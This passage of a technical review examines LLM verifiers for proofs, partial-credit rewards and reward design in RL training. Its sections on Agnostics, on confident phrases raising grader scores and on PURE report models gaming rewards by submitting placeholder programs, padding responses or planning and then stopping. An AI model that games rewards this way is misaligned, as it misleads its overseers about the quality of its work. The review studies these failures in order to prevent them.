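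A grader can easily check whether the plan includes untreated plots. To judge whether it includes enough plots, the grader needs to know how much yields vary from field to field, and may have to guess. A plan could earn all 7 points and still fail because of a soil problem that nobody thought to put in the rubric. It could also be excellent in design but address a question that isn't worth asking.

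If a proof earns 5 points for showing that a sequence is bounded, and the grader is right, another attempt can build on that result. A plan for a wheat study can earn the same 5 points for having features that good plans usually have, but it has not yet produced any findings about wheat.

Experts could compare plans written before and after training without knowing which is which. That would show whether researchers prefer the plans with higher marks, and it would catch models that have only learned the rubric's wording. To find out whether the plans lead to better research, someone would have to carry out a sample of them, including some with low marks.

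## How reliable verifiers are when no solution is known

Most of the graders described so far used a reference solution or a rubric based on one. When no solution is known, a verifier has only the problem and the response. How much it can check then depends on what it has to judge: whether a step is valid, whether the whole argument is complete, or whether a valid step brings a solution nearer.

### Validity, completeness and progress

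The Collatz problem, which dates from the 1930s, shows how these judgements can differ. Its rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. The task is to prove that repeating this rule always leads to 1, whatever the starting number. It is enough to prove that every starting number above 1 eventually leads to a smaller one, because the same argument then applies to the smaller number.

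Even numbers lead to a smaller number in one step. A number of the form 4k + 1, with k at least 1, leads to 12k + 4, then 6k + 2, then 3k + 1, which is smaller. These two cases cover three quarters of all numbers, and a similar calculation for numbers of the form 16k + 3 brings the share to 81%.

A verifier can redo the algebra to confirm that each step is valid. It needs only the step, the earlier results the step uses, and known theorems.

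To judge completeness, a verifier has to read the whole argument and check that it covers every case, proves every claim it relies on, avoids circular reasoning and answers the question asked. The verifier doesn't need a known solution to do this. For example, it can reject the response above as a proof because the response doesn't address the number 7.

Progress is much harder to judge. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that more calculations of this kind can bring the share of numbers covered as close to 100% as one likes, yet the problem stayed open for decades afterwards, so going from 75% to 81% may not bring a solution closer. Judging whether a step helps requires knowing something about the rest of the solution. A reference solution shows at least one way to finish, and sampled continuations show whether some model can finish from a given point. For an unsolved problem, neither is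 available, so a verifier's score for progress is only a guess based on other problems.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *RefGrader* that partial credit is ambiguous when the grader can't complete the approach a response attempted, even if the grader knows a solution by another method.

### Marking with and without a reference solution

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models grade proofs without a reference solution. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors in them, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Human experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Twenty models then marked them with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and 14 of those models also marked them with neither.

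The measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D / D_random

D is the average squared difference between two graders' marks for the same solution, and D_random is the same average after shuffling one grader's marks among the solutions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a grader that gives every solution the same mark scores 0. Because the differences are squared, one disagreement of four points counts as much as 16 disagreements of one point.

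The table shows results for nine of the models, using the rounded average of 16 marks for each solution. The last two columns show how many points too many (+) or too few (−) the model gave on average. The DeepSeek and Claude models reasoned at length before marking.

| Model | κ with reference | κ without | Bias with reference | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
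| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | +1.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 | +1.83 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.81 |

Two human graders agreed with each other at 0.76. The best model score was 0.69 with the reference and marking scheme, and 0.53 without them.

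Some weaker models graded more accurately without a marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues found that a scheme leads small models to award most of the points on each of its lines, which explains why GPT-5 mini gave 1.5 points too many with the scheme and almost none too many without it.

Kappa penalises a grader that is always generous by the same amount, but this constant offset makes no difference under GRPO. Ordinary correlation ignores it too. Without the reference, the highest correlation between a model's marks and the experts' marks fell from 0.72 to 0.61, compared with 0.89 between the two human graders. So the models got worse at ranking the solutions, not just at setting the right overall level.

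Part of the drop comes from the missing marking scheme, because even a grader that finds every error has to guess how many points to deduct for each one. People would probably agree less without the scheme too. On the other hand, the test is easier than marking attempts at an unsolved problem, because the planted errors are in otherwise correct solutions, and a strong model may be able to solve the problem itself or may have seen its solution in training. With only 48 solutions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could also be due to chance.

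Attempts to improve the graders helped mainly when a reference was available. Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on solutions with machine-inserted errors raised its kappa from 0.02 to 0.35 with the reference, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without it. Another method makes the model argue for each possible mark and then judge its own arguments. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's kappa to 0.57 with the reference, but the method requires one.

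Mahdavi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a single grader without a reference. It marked 90 of its own solutions to IMO shortlist problems, and twelve models' solutions to problems from the 2025 IMO and USAMO. Kappa was 0.43 on the first set and 0.36 on the second, and the average errors were 1.76 and 2.32 points. Giving every proof the average mark would have produced slightly smaller errors of 1.68 and 1.87 points.

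The grader's marks still tracked the human marks to some extent, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 on both sets. Most of the error came from proofs that deserved 0 to 4 points, which the grader marked too generously, often crediting incomplete outlines. It was more accurate on proofs that deserved 5 or more, so it would do well if it only had to separate correct or nearly correct proofs from the rest. But when every rollout on a hard problem fails, most of the proofs deserve low marks, and the grader is least reliable on those. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave the grader reference solutions from an online forum and had it derive a rubric from them, its marks came substantially closer to the human ones.

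### Finding errors as the problems get harder

Benchmarks with labels for individual steps test validity more directly. In ProcessBench (2024), a verifier has to find the first error in solutions to grade-school through olympiad problems, about 90% of which have a short final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent competition problems, most of which require a proof or another open-ended response. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient support or built on an earlier error.

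Each score in the next table is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on flawed ones, both in percent. A coin flip would score 50 on single steps, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 0.

| Verifier | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
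| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Giving credit for the correct beginning of a solution depends on finding the first error, which is harder than telling that the solution contains one. On this task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. VPPO used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier to decide how much of a wrong response deserved credit. GPT-OSS-20B, which graded QED-Nano's proofs during training, was good at telling that a solution contained an error but much worse at finding the first one. Its score for finding the first error rose from 45.3 to 57.8 when Pandit and colleagues asked it to judge every step and took the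 first step it rejected as the answer.

Weak verifiers failed mostly because they accepted nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for every input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases and left one out. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. It failed to recognize that the arguments were incomplete, though what they did prove could be right.

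The verifiers' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a verifier needs some of that ability itself. Pandit and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, because three models judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. This is a low bar, because a verifier that accepts every step is right exactly as often as the steps are. A model does better than that if it flags more incorrect steps than correct ones.

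Longer reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 short checks by GPT-OSS-20B made almost no difference. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) similarly reports that voting barely helps verifiers reject more wrong steps. Voting removes random errors, but a model that usually overlooks a certain gap will overlook it in most of the votes.

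Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used newer models and a stricter rule that rejects a step if any of several runs flags an error in it. They also had the model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check every module separately. One olympiad proof established that a set can't contain both d and −d, then used this in a later lemma as if all nonzero members had the same sign. This doesn't follow, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The verifier caught the mistake when the earlier result was placed next to the lemma.

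They tested this method and ordinary checking on three kinds of proof:

| Proofs | Model | Runs | Errors found, ordinary checking | Errors found, with modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | about 90% | about 90% |
| 100 research papers whose authors later reported errors | GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | under 60% | about 60% |
| 16 attempts at research problems | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 54% | 66% |

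The attempts in the last row come from First Proof, a project that tests models on problems from mathematicians' own research. No leading model could solve these problems when the organisers released them, so they come closest to problems beyond the verifier's ability. Even with a stronger model, ordinary checking missed nearly half of the errors that expert referees had found, and about a quarter of its objections matched no such error. Extra runs barely helped ordinary checking and raised the module method only to 71%. The sample is small, and Barkallah and colleagues kept only attempts on which the referees agreed, so it may leave out the attempts that are hardest to judge. OpenAI attempted the project's first ten problems and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

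Training a verifier on easier problems doesn't fully prepare it for harder ones. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter verifier helped choose among sampled answers to geometry problems. On hard problems, the most common answer was right 42.9% of the time. A verifier trained on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, and one also trained on hard problems raised it to 53.4%. Training on hard problems requires correct labels for them, which nobody has for unsolved problems.

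The newest models can be very accurate when the criteria are explicit and there is evidence to inspect. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol checked 2,586 criteria for completed agent tasks and got 65 wrong with the best set-up and 1,204 wrong with another. These criteria concern what an agent did or produced, so the results are little evidence of how well models can judge whether an unfinished proof is on the right track.

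### When almost every attempt is wrong

When correct attempts are rare, even an accurate verifier can accept more wrong attempts than correct ones. Suppose 0.1% of attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it would accept 90 of the 100 correct ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 accepted attempts, or 4.3%, would be correct.

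In general, if p is the share of attempts that are correct, t the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, then

share of accepted attempts that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With t = 90% and f = 2%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Correct attempts | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
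| 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

A benchmark in which half the proofs are correct can therefore make a verifier look far more reliable than it would be on problems the model almost never solves. The assumption that it accepts only 2% of flawed solutions is also optimistic. GPT-5's scores for whole solutions on Hard2Verify imply that it accepted either about 6% or about 14% of them. At either rate, if 0.1% of attempts were correct, only about 1% of the attempts it accepted would be correct.

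Reinforcement learning rewards the wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. With the original rates, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a correct attempt, but 28% contain a wrong one that the verifier accepts. When the verifier accepts only one rollout in a group, GRPO reinforces it equally strongly whether it is right or wrong, so most of these updates favour wrong attempts. This assumes that f stays at 2%, but training tends to raise it.

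Stricter checking increases the share of accepted attempts that are correct. If a verifier accepts 60% of correct attempts but only 0.2% of wrong ones, that share rises from 4.3% to 23%, though the verifier now rejects a third of the correct attempts it used to accept. Requiring approval from two verifiers with the original rates would raise the share to 67%, but only if their mistakes were independent. The gain would be much smaller if both verifiers missed the same gaps.

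The same arithmetic applies to judging progress. If one valid step in a thousand brings a solution nearer, and a verifier with the original rates is used to find such steps, about 96% of the steps it credits won't help.

### What a formal check settles

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids the base-rate problem because it accepts almost no invalid proofs. If f is practically zero, nearly every accepted proof is valid, however rare valid proofs are. Lean checks that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms and definitions used, but it can't check that this formal theorem is the one people wanted to prove. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a careless translation can produce a different and easier problem.

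People still have to read the formal statement, but that is much less work than reading the proof. When OpenAI released ten formalised results earlier in 2026 with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the Italian website noze noted in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Similarly, in the Lean project's benchmark, a program checks submitted solutions, while new problem statements go through careful review.

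A formal check also can't show whether a result is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of OpenAI's ten results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

Lean can establish less about an unfinished proof. An author can mark a gap with a placeholder and have Lean check the rest. This shows that the theorem follows from the missing lemma, but the lemma could be false or as hard to prove as the theorem. In the extreme case, the lemma restates the theorem, and the check succeeds even though the author has made no progress.

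Many research proofs can't yet be checked formally. Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries such as Lean's lack much of modern mathematics, and that formalising research can take experts months or years even with AI assistance.

In its next release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation.

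The other results need careful checking because even a good informal verifier could leave many mistakes in a collection of this size. As a rough calculation, suppose each family came from one problem, and an informal verifier with the 90% and 2% rates had selected 372 of 4,000 attempts. About 73 of the selected attempts, or one in five, would be wrong. OpenAI's selection worked differently, so this isn't an estimate of the errors in its release.

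Errors came to light quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Lean would reject a step with such an error if the formal statement matched the intended one. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no formal check.

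Informal checks of these results are hard to interpret. A mathematician writing in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one high-profile result, and the response described it as "a serious hallucination". That could be a correct warning or a false alarm, and the response included a recommendation for a complete expert audit. Experts may struggle too, since the mathematician's colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

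The formalised results could still be used to test how well verifiers judge progress without a known solution. Researchers could collect failed attempts at these problems from before the release, have verifiers without access to the new proofs rank them, and then see which attempts a strong model can finish when given the proof's key ideas as hints. An attempt that the model can't finish might still lead to a different solution, so success on this test would be more informative than failure.

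## When partial credit favours safe, incomplete answers

Partial credit can train a model to give partial answers instead of attempting full solutions, even if every mark is accurate. Training raises the average reward, and a reliable partial answer can get a higher average reward than a full attempt that usually fails.

### A certain 3 points or a chance of 7

Suppose a problem is worth 7 points and the model can approach it in two ways. The safe approach always earns 3 points. The risky one solves the whole problem with probability 0.2 and otherwise earns nothing. If the reward is the share of points earned, the safe approach averages 3/7, or about 0.43, and the risky one averages 0.20. Training therefore favours the approach that never solves the problem until the risky approach's chance of success exceeds 3/7. A binary reward would favour the risky approach from the start, as long as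 some attempts succeed.

The conflict arises only if attempting a full solution puts the partial marks at risk. In the earlier proof about divisors, a response that earns 3 points and then fails at the next step usually keeps those points, so it loses nothing by continuing. But a program that replaces a slow method with a faster one may contain a bug and fail tests that the slow program passed. A long attempt may also hit the length limit, and a grader may deduct points for a false claim.

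Squaring the reward reverses the choice. The safe approach now averages (3/7)² = 0.18, while the risky one still averages 0.20 because 1² = 1. In general, if the safe answer's score is s, the chance of a full solution is p and the reward is the score to the power k, the risky approach earns more on average when

p > s^k

For s = 3/7, k must be at least 6 when p is 1% and at least 17 when p is one in a million. With k = 17, the 3-point answer earns about 0.0000006, so the partial credit has almost disappeared. If p is zero, no exponent is large enough, because s^k is always positive.

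GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 with eight safe rollouts and eight risky ones, all the risky rollouts fail 17% of the time. The safe ones then get an advantage of +1 for any k, because the group contains only two different rewards. When a risky rollout succeeds, the standard deviation is larger, which shrinks the penalty on the safe answers. Averaged over all groups, the safe answers' advantage is +0.44 without squaring and +0.11 with squaring. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it follows the condition above.

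### How training makes full attempts rarer

Each update towards the safe approach also leaves the model with fewer attempts at a full solution to learn from. If half of all rollouts are risky and a fifth of those succeed, 81% of groups of 16 contain a full solution. If only 5% of rollouts are risky, that falls to 15% at the same success rate. Even if training on other problems raised the risky approach's chance of success above 3/7, the model would rarely sample the risky attempts that would show the improvement.

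*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can settle on a mediocre answer even when the best answer involves no risk. In its simplified setting, the model chooses from a fixed set of outputs for one prompt, and training follows the exact average update. The reward is 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. Each output has a score that determines its probability, and the score changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage.

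For example, suppose the best output starts with a probability of 1% and the mediocre one with 10%. The average reward is then −0.80, so their advantages are 1.80 and 1.60. Multiplying each advantage by the output's probability gives growth rates of 0.018 and 0.160, so the mediocre output's score grows almost nine times as fast. As the mediocre output's probability approaches 1, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best output's advantage falls to about 0.2, and its small probability makes the update smaller still.

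Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre output the lowest reward avoids the delay, because probability then moves directly to the best one. The proof assumes that training on one output doesn't directly change the scores of the others. If the mediocre and best outputs are similar, learning one can help the model learn the other, so the mediocre output need not cause a delay.

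They also tested this on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO and prompts with two added requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and a binary reward gave 1 only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could teach it only that one, while the binary reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

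This depends on the model sometimes meeting both requirements before training. Shang and colleagues also found exceptions where the model quickly learned both requirements from partial credit despite a large initial difference, even when the binary reward failed.

### Progress that leads away from a solution

It matters how similar partial and full answers are, because a high-scoring attempt may use a method that can't be extended. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. For each number in a grid, a program has to multiply all the other numbers together and report the remainder after dividing the product by 12,345. One program multiplies every number in the grid together, then divides by each number in turn. It passes 84% of the tests before the huge integers make it too slow.

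Keeping only remainders would make the integers small, but the division step would no longer work. A full solution can instead multiply the product of the numbers before each position by the product of those after it. In the example, a program closer to a full solution passes fewer tests because of a logical error, so training on the share of tests passed favours the slow program.

To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues took 392 problems that a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 rollouts, and used a stronger model to get a correct program for each. They made one small GRPO update from the failed rollouts, using the share of tests passed as the reward. This hardly changed the probability of the correct program. The probability rose noticeably more when they added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group.

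A language model then classified each failed program as either fixable with a small change or deeply flawed, such as one using the wrong algorithm. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring deeply flawed program passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one deeply flawed program had a positive advantage while a fixable one had a negative advantage.

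The share of tests passed is still somewhat informative, since the best fixable program scored at least as well in the other 63.5% of mixed groups. The judge compared each failed program with only one correct program, so it may have counted some unfinished but valid alternatives as deeply flawed.

Rewards can also be absent from the step that decides whether a task succeeds. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, measured reward density as the share of possible moves that earn a reward. In a small grid world, 3 of 101 moves led to the exit and earned a reward. Deleting up to four unrewarded moves raised the density from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%, but an agent moving at random for 200,000 steps, in episodes of at most 12 to 14 steps, then reached the exit less often.

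The experiment shows that density is a poor measure of difficulty, since a denser reward can coincide with a lower success rate. It doesn't show that adding partial credit lowers success, because the deletions removed some of the agent's options without adding any rewards, and the agent wasn't learning.

Their training experiments are more directly relevant to partial credit. Four agents had to cross three coloured lasers to reach an exit. An agent can safely block a laser of its own colour so that others can pass, but a laser of another colour kills it. The agents earned 1 point for reaching the exit or collecting a gem, lost 1 for dying, and got nothing for crossing a laser. Five algorithms, including two designed to find subgoals by themselves, failed to learn the task in 4 million steps, over 16 random seeds each. When Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded each agent's first crossing of each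 laser, all five learned the task.

On a smaller map, delaying the crossing reward by up to four steps made the agents do worse, and longer delays hurt more, although the number of rewards stayed the same. Partial credit helped when it came promptly after a step that every solution needed. This result may not carry over to GRPO, because these agents learn value estimates, which shaping can improve, and GRPO does not.

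### Higher partial scores without more full solutions

Li and colleagues also compared the share of tests passed with the binary reward in otherwise identical training runs. Each run used 16 rollouts per problem and lasted 768 steps. The table shows the percentage of 403 held-out programming problems that the models solved in full:

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, share of tests |
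|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit lowered pass@16 by about 2 points in all four comparisons. In the first, it gave the model an early lead that later disappeared. The two versions of that model solved almost the same training problems, differing on only 97 of 3,521.

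Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Magistral*, where they trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps. Compared with a binary reward, rewarding the share of tests passed let them discard only a third as much data for lack of variation in rewards, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. *Beyond Binary* (2026) also reports that using the raw share of tests passed as the only reward did worse than GRPO with an outcome reward, especially on harder benchmarks.

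These results conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, who found that partial-credit rewards clearly beat the binary reward on LiveCodeBench. They counted only the tests passed before the first failure, and used a different version of the model and different training data. No experiment has shown which of these differences matters.

*Agnostics* (2025) describes a clearer case of settling for partial credit. Qwen3-4B was trained to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions. The model often described its answer as a draft and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed something like "0".

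The safe-or-risky calculation predicts this, because a program that prints "0" reliably earns at least 0.2, which beats a real attempt that has less than a 20% chance of success and earns nothing if it fails. On 105 held-out contest problems, the full-solve rate was 24.8% with the binary reward but only 13.3% and 15.6% in two runs with partial credit. On LiveCodeBench problems, it was 23.0% with the binary reward and 18.6% and 20.2% with partial credit. The LiveCodeBench difference is less certain, since two other binary-reward runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

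*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) also gives a reward of 0.2 to programs that run but produce a wrong answer, and warns that a higher value could make a model settle for plausible but invalid programs. The results in *Agnostics* suggest that even 0.2 can be too high when the model's chance of success is low.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to widen the reward gap between partial and complete answers. *CrossEnv* (2026) does this only slightly, giving up to 0.85 for progress, 0.10 for finishing the task and up to 0.05 for finishing quickly. An earlier version of Yang and colleagues' terminal-agent reward gave at most 0.4 for an unfinished task and 1 for a complete one. *Bench2Robust* (2026) caps the reward for unfinished tasks at 0.3. It keeps some partial credit because otherwise every rollout would get the same reward on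 38% of the training tasks.

The next table applies these rewards to the earlier group of eight safe rollouts and eight risky ones, where each safe answer completes 3/7 of the task and each risky attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. It leaves out penalties and speed bonuses. The last column shows the safe answers' average advantage under GRPO, so a negative number means training favours the risky attempts.

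| Reward | Safe answer earns | Full solution earns | Average advantage of safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of marks | 0.43 | 1 | +0.44 |
| Small completion bonus (*CrossEnv*) | 0.36 | 0.95 | +0.38 |
| Squared share of marks | 0.18 | 1 | +0.11 |
| Partial credit up to 0.4 | 0.17 | 1 | +0.10 |
| Partial credit up to 0.3 | 0.13 | 1 | +0.04 |
| Partial credit only in all-failed groups | 0.43 or 0 | 1 | −0.13 |
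| Binary | 0 | 1 | −0.30 |

The small bonus changes little. Squaring the marks or limiting partial credit to 0.3 or 0.4 gives the risky approach a higher average reward than the safe one, but GRPO still favours the safe one because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small rewards in groups where every attempt fails. An algorithm without that division avoids this problem, but the model then learns less from the smaller partial rewards on problems it never solves. Squaring reduces the credit for early progress most, from 0.14 to 0.02 for a single point out of 7.

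Giving partial credit only in groups where every answer fails, as Agrawal and colleagues do with step scores, works better in this example. If a group contains a full solution, the safe answers earn nothing, and training makes them less likely. But if the chance of success is 5% instead of 20%, about two thirds of the groups contain no success, and the safe answers' average advantage rises to +0.57. This method therefore needs either groups large enough to include some successes or partial credit that leads towards a full solution.

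*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a failed rollout partial credit for code similar to that of the correct rollouts in its group, and none when the whole group fails. All-failed groups then can't push the model towards a safe answer, but the model also can't learn from them which failure came closer.

Switching to the binary reward once partial credit has made full solutions more common removes the incentive to settle for incomplete answers. The timing matters because most groups still have no success if the switch comes too early, and the model may have nearly stopped making full attempts if it comes too late. Li and colleagues switched after 256 of 768 steps and got 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, almost the same as with the binary reward alone. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) made the same kind of switch on problems the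 model had never solved.

*VH-GPO* (2026) keeps partial credit out of training. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent's score depends on how many of the requested features its purchase has. The paper reports this score in evaluation, but in training the agent receives a task reward only if its purchase meets every request. Buying a roughly suitable product therefore earns no task reward, but the agent must sometimes find a perfect match before it can learn from this reward.

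*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives credit for reaching intermediate points of a reference solution. A response that reaches a later point also gets full credit for the earlier ones it skipped, so a shortcut to the answer loses no credit. The best policies are the same as under the outcome reward. But a model that solves the full problem only 20% of the time may still get more reward by reliably stopping halfway than by attempting the whole solution.

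## How models exploit step scores and rubrics

Even accurate partial marks can misdirect training, and step verifiers and graders also give inaccurate ones. If some feature of a response raises its score without improving the work, training makes that feature more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise the scoring mistake, as long as it sometimes produces the feature. The result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the model gets no better at the intended task.

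The risk is greatest in all-failed groups. Suppose a grader gives wrong responses 0.2 but adds 0.1 for a certain confident phrase, and an answer checker gives correct responses 1. Only the fourth response in each group contains the phrase:

| Group | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All four wrong | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| First one correct | 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.72, −0.67, −0.67, −0.37 |

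In the group where every response failed, training reinforces the phrase as strongly as it would a full solution. A single correct response makes the phrase's advantage negative, unless that response also contains the phrase. Correct answers to other problems can also help, because a habit that earns partial credit on an unsolved problem loses reward when it causes a wrong answer on a problem that a checker can grade.

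### Summed scores and the weakest step

DeepSeek listed step verifiers among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model, and warned of reward hacking. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame much of the problem on the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Under a sum, every extra step with a positive score adds reward. Their method, PURE, instead judges a response by its weakest step. If the verifier gives the n steps scores r₁ to r_n, and step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

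min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps after the weakest one get no credit or blame because they don't affect the minimum. The table applies both rules to a response from one of their training runs. The response's first three steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry it out.

| Step | Verifier score | Credit with summed scores | Credit with the weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
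| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, summing the step scores makes all the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, so the model learns to plan and then stop. The weakest-step rule makes every step up to the seventh less likely.

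PURE approximates this rule by replacing each score r_i with

r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]

and then adding up the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value in the experiments, step 7 gets 82% of the weight in this example.

The weakest-step rule still gives the model an incentive to stop early. If the model wrote only the three planning steps, their lowest score would be 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the rule removes the reward for padding but favours short responses that take no risks.

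Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 steps, even in a run that also rewarded correct answers. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The verifier wasn't unusually weak, since it slightly beat the best earlier average on ProcessBench. With the weakest-step rule, the models improved:

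| Model | No training | Step scores only | Correct answers only | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

These are average accuracies in percent for each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show what happened later. Every run that used only step scores ended in reward hacking. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, this began at step 270, when the verifier's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply.

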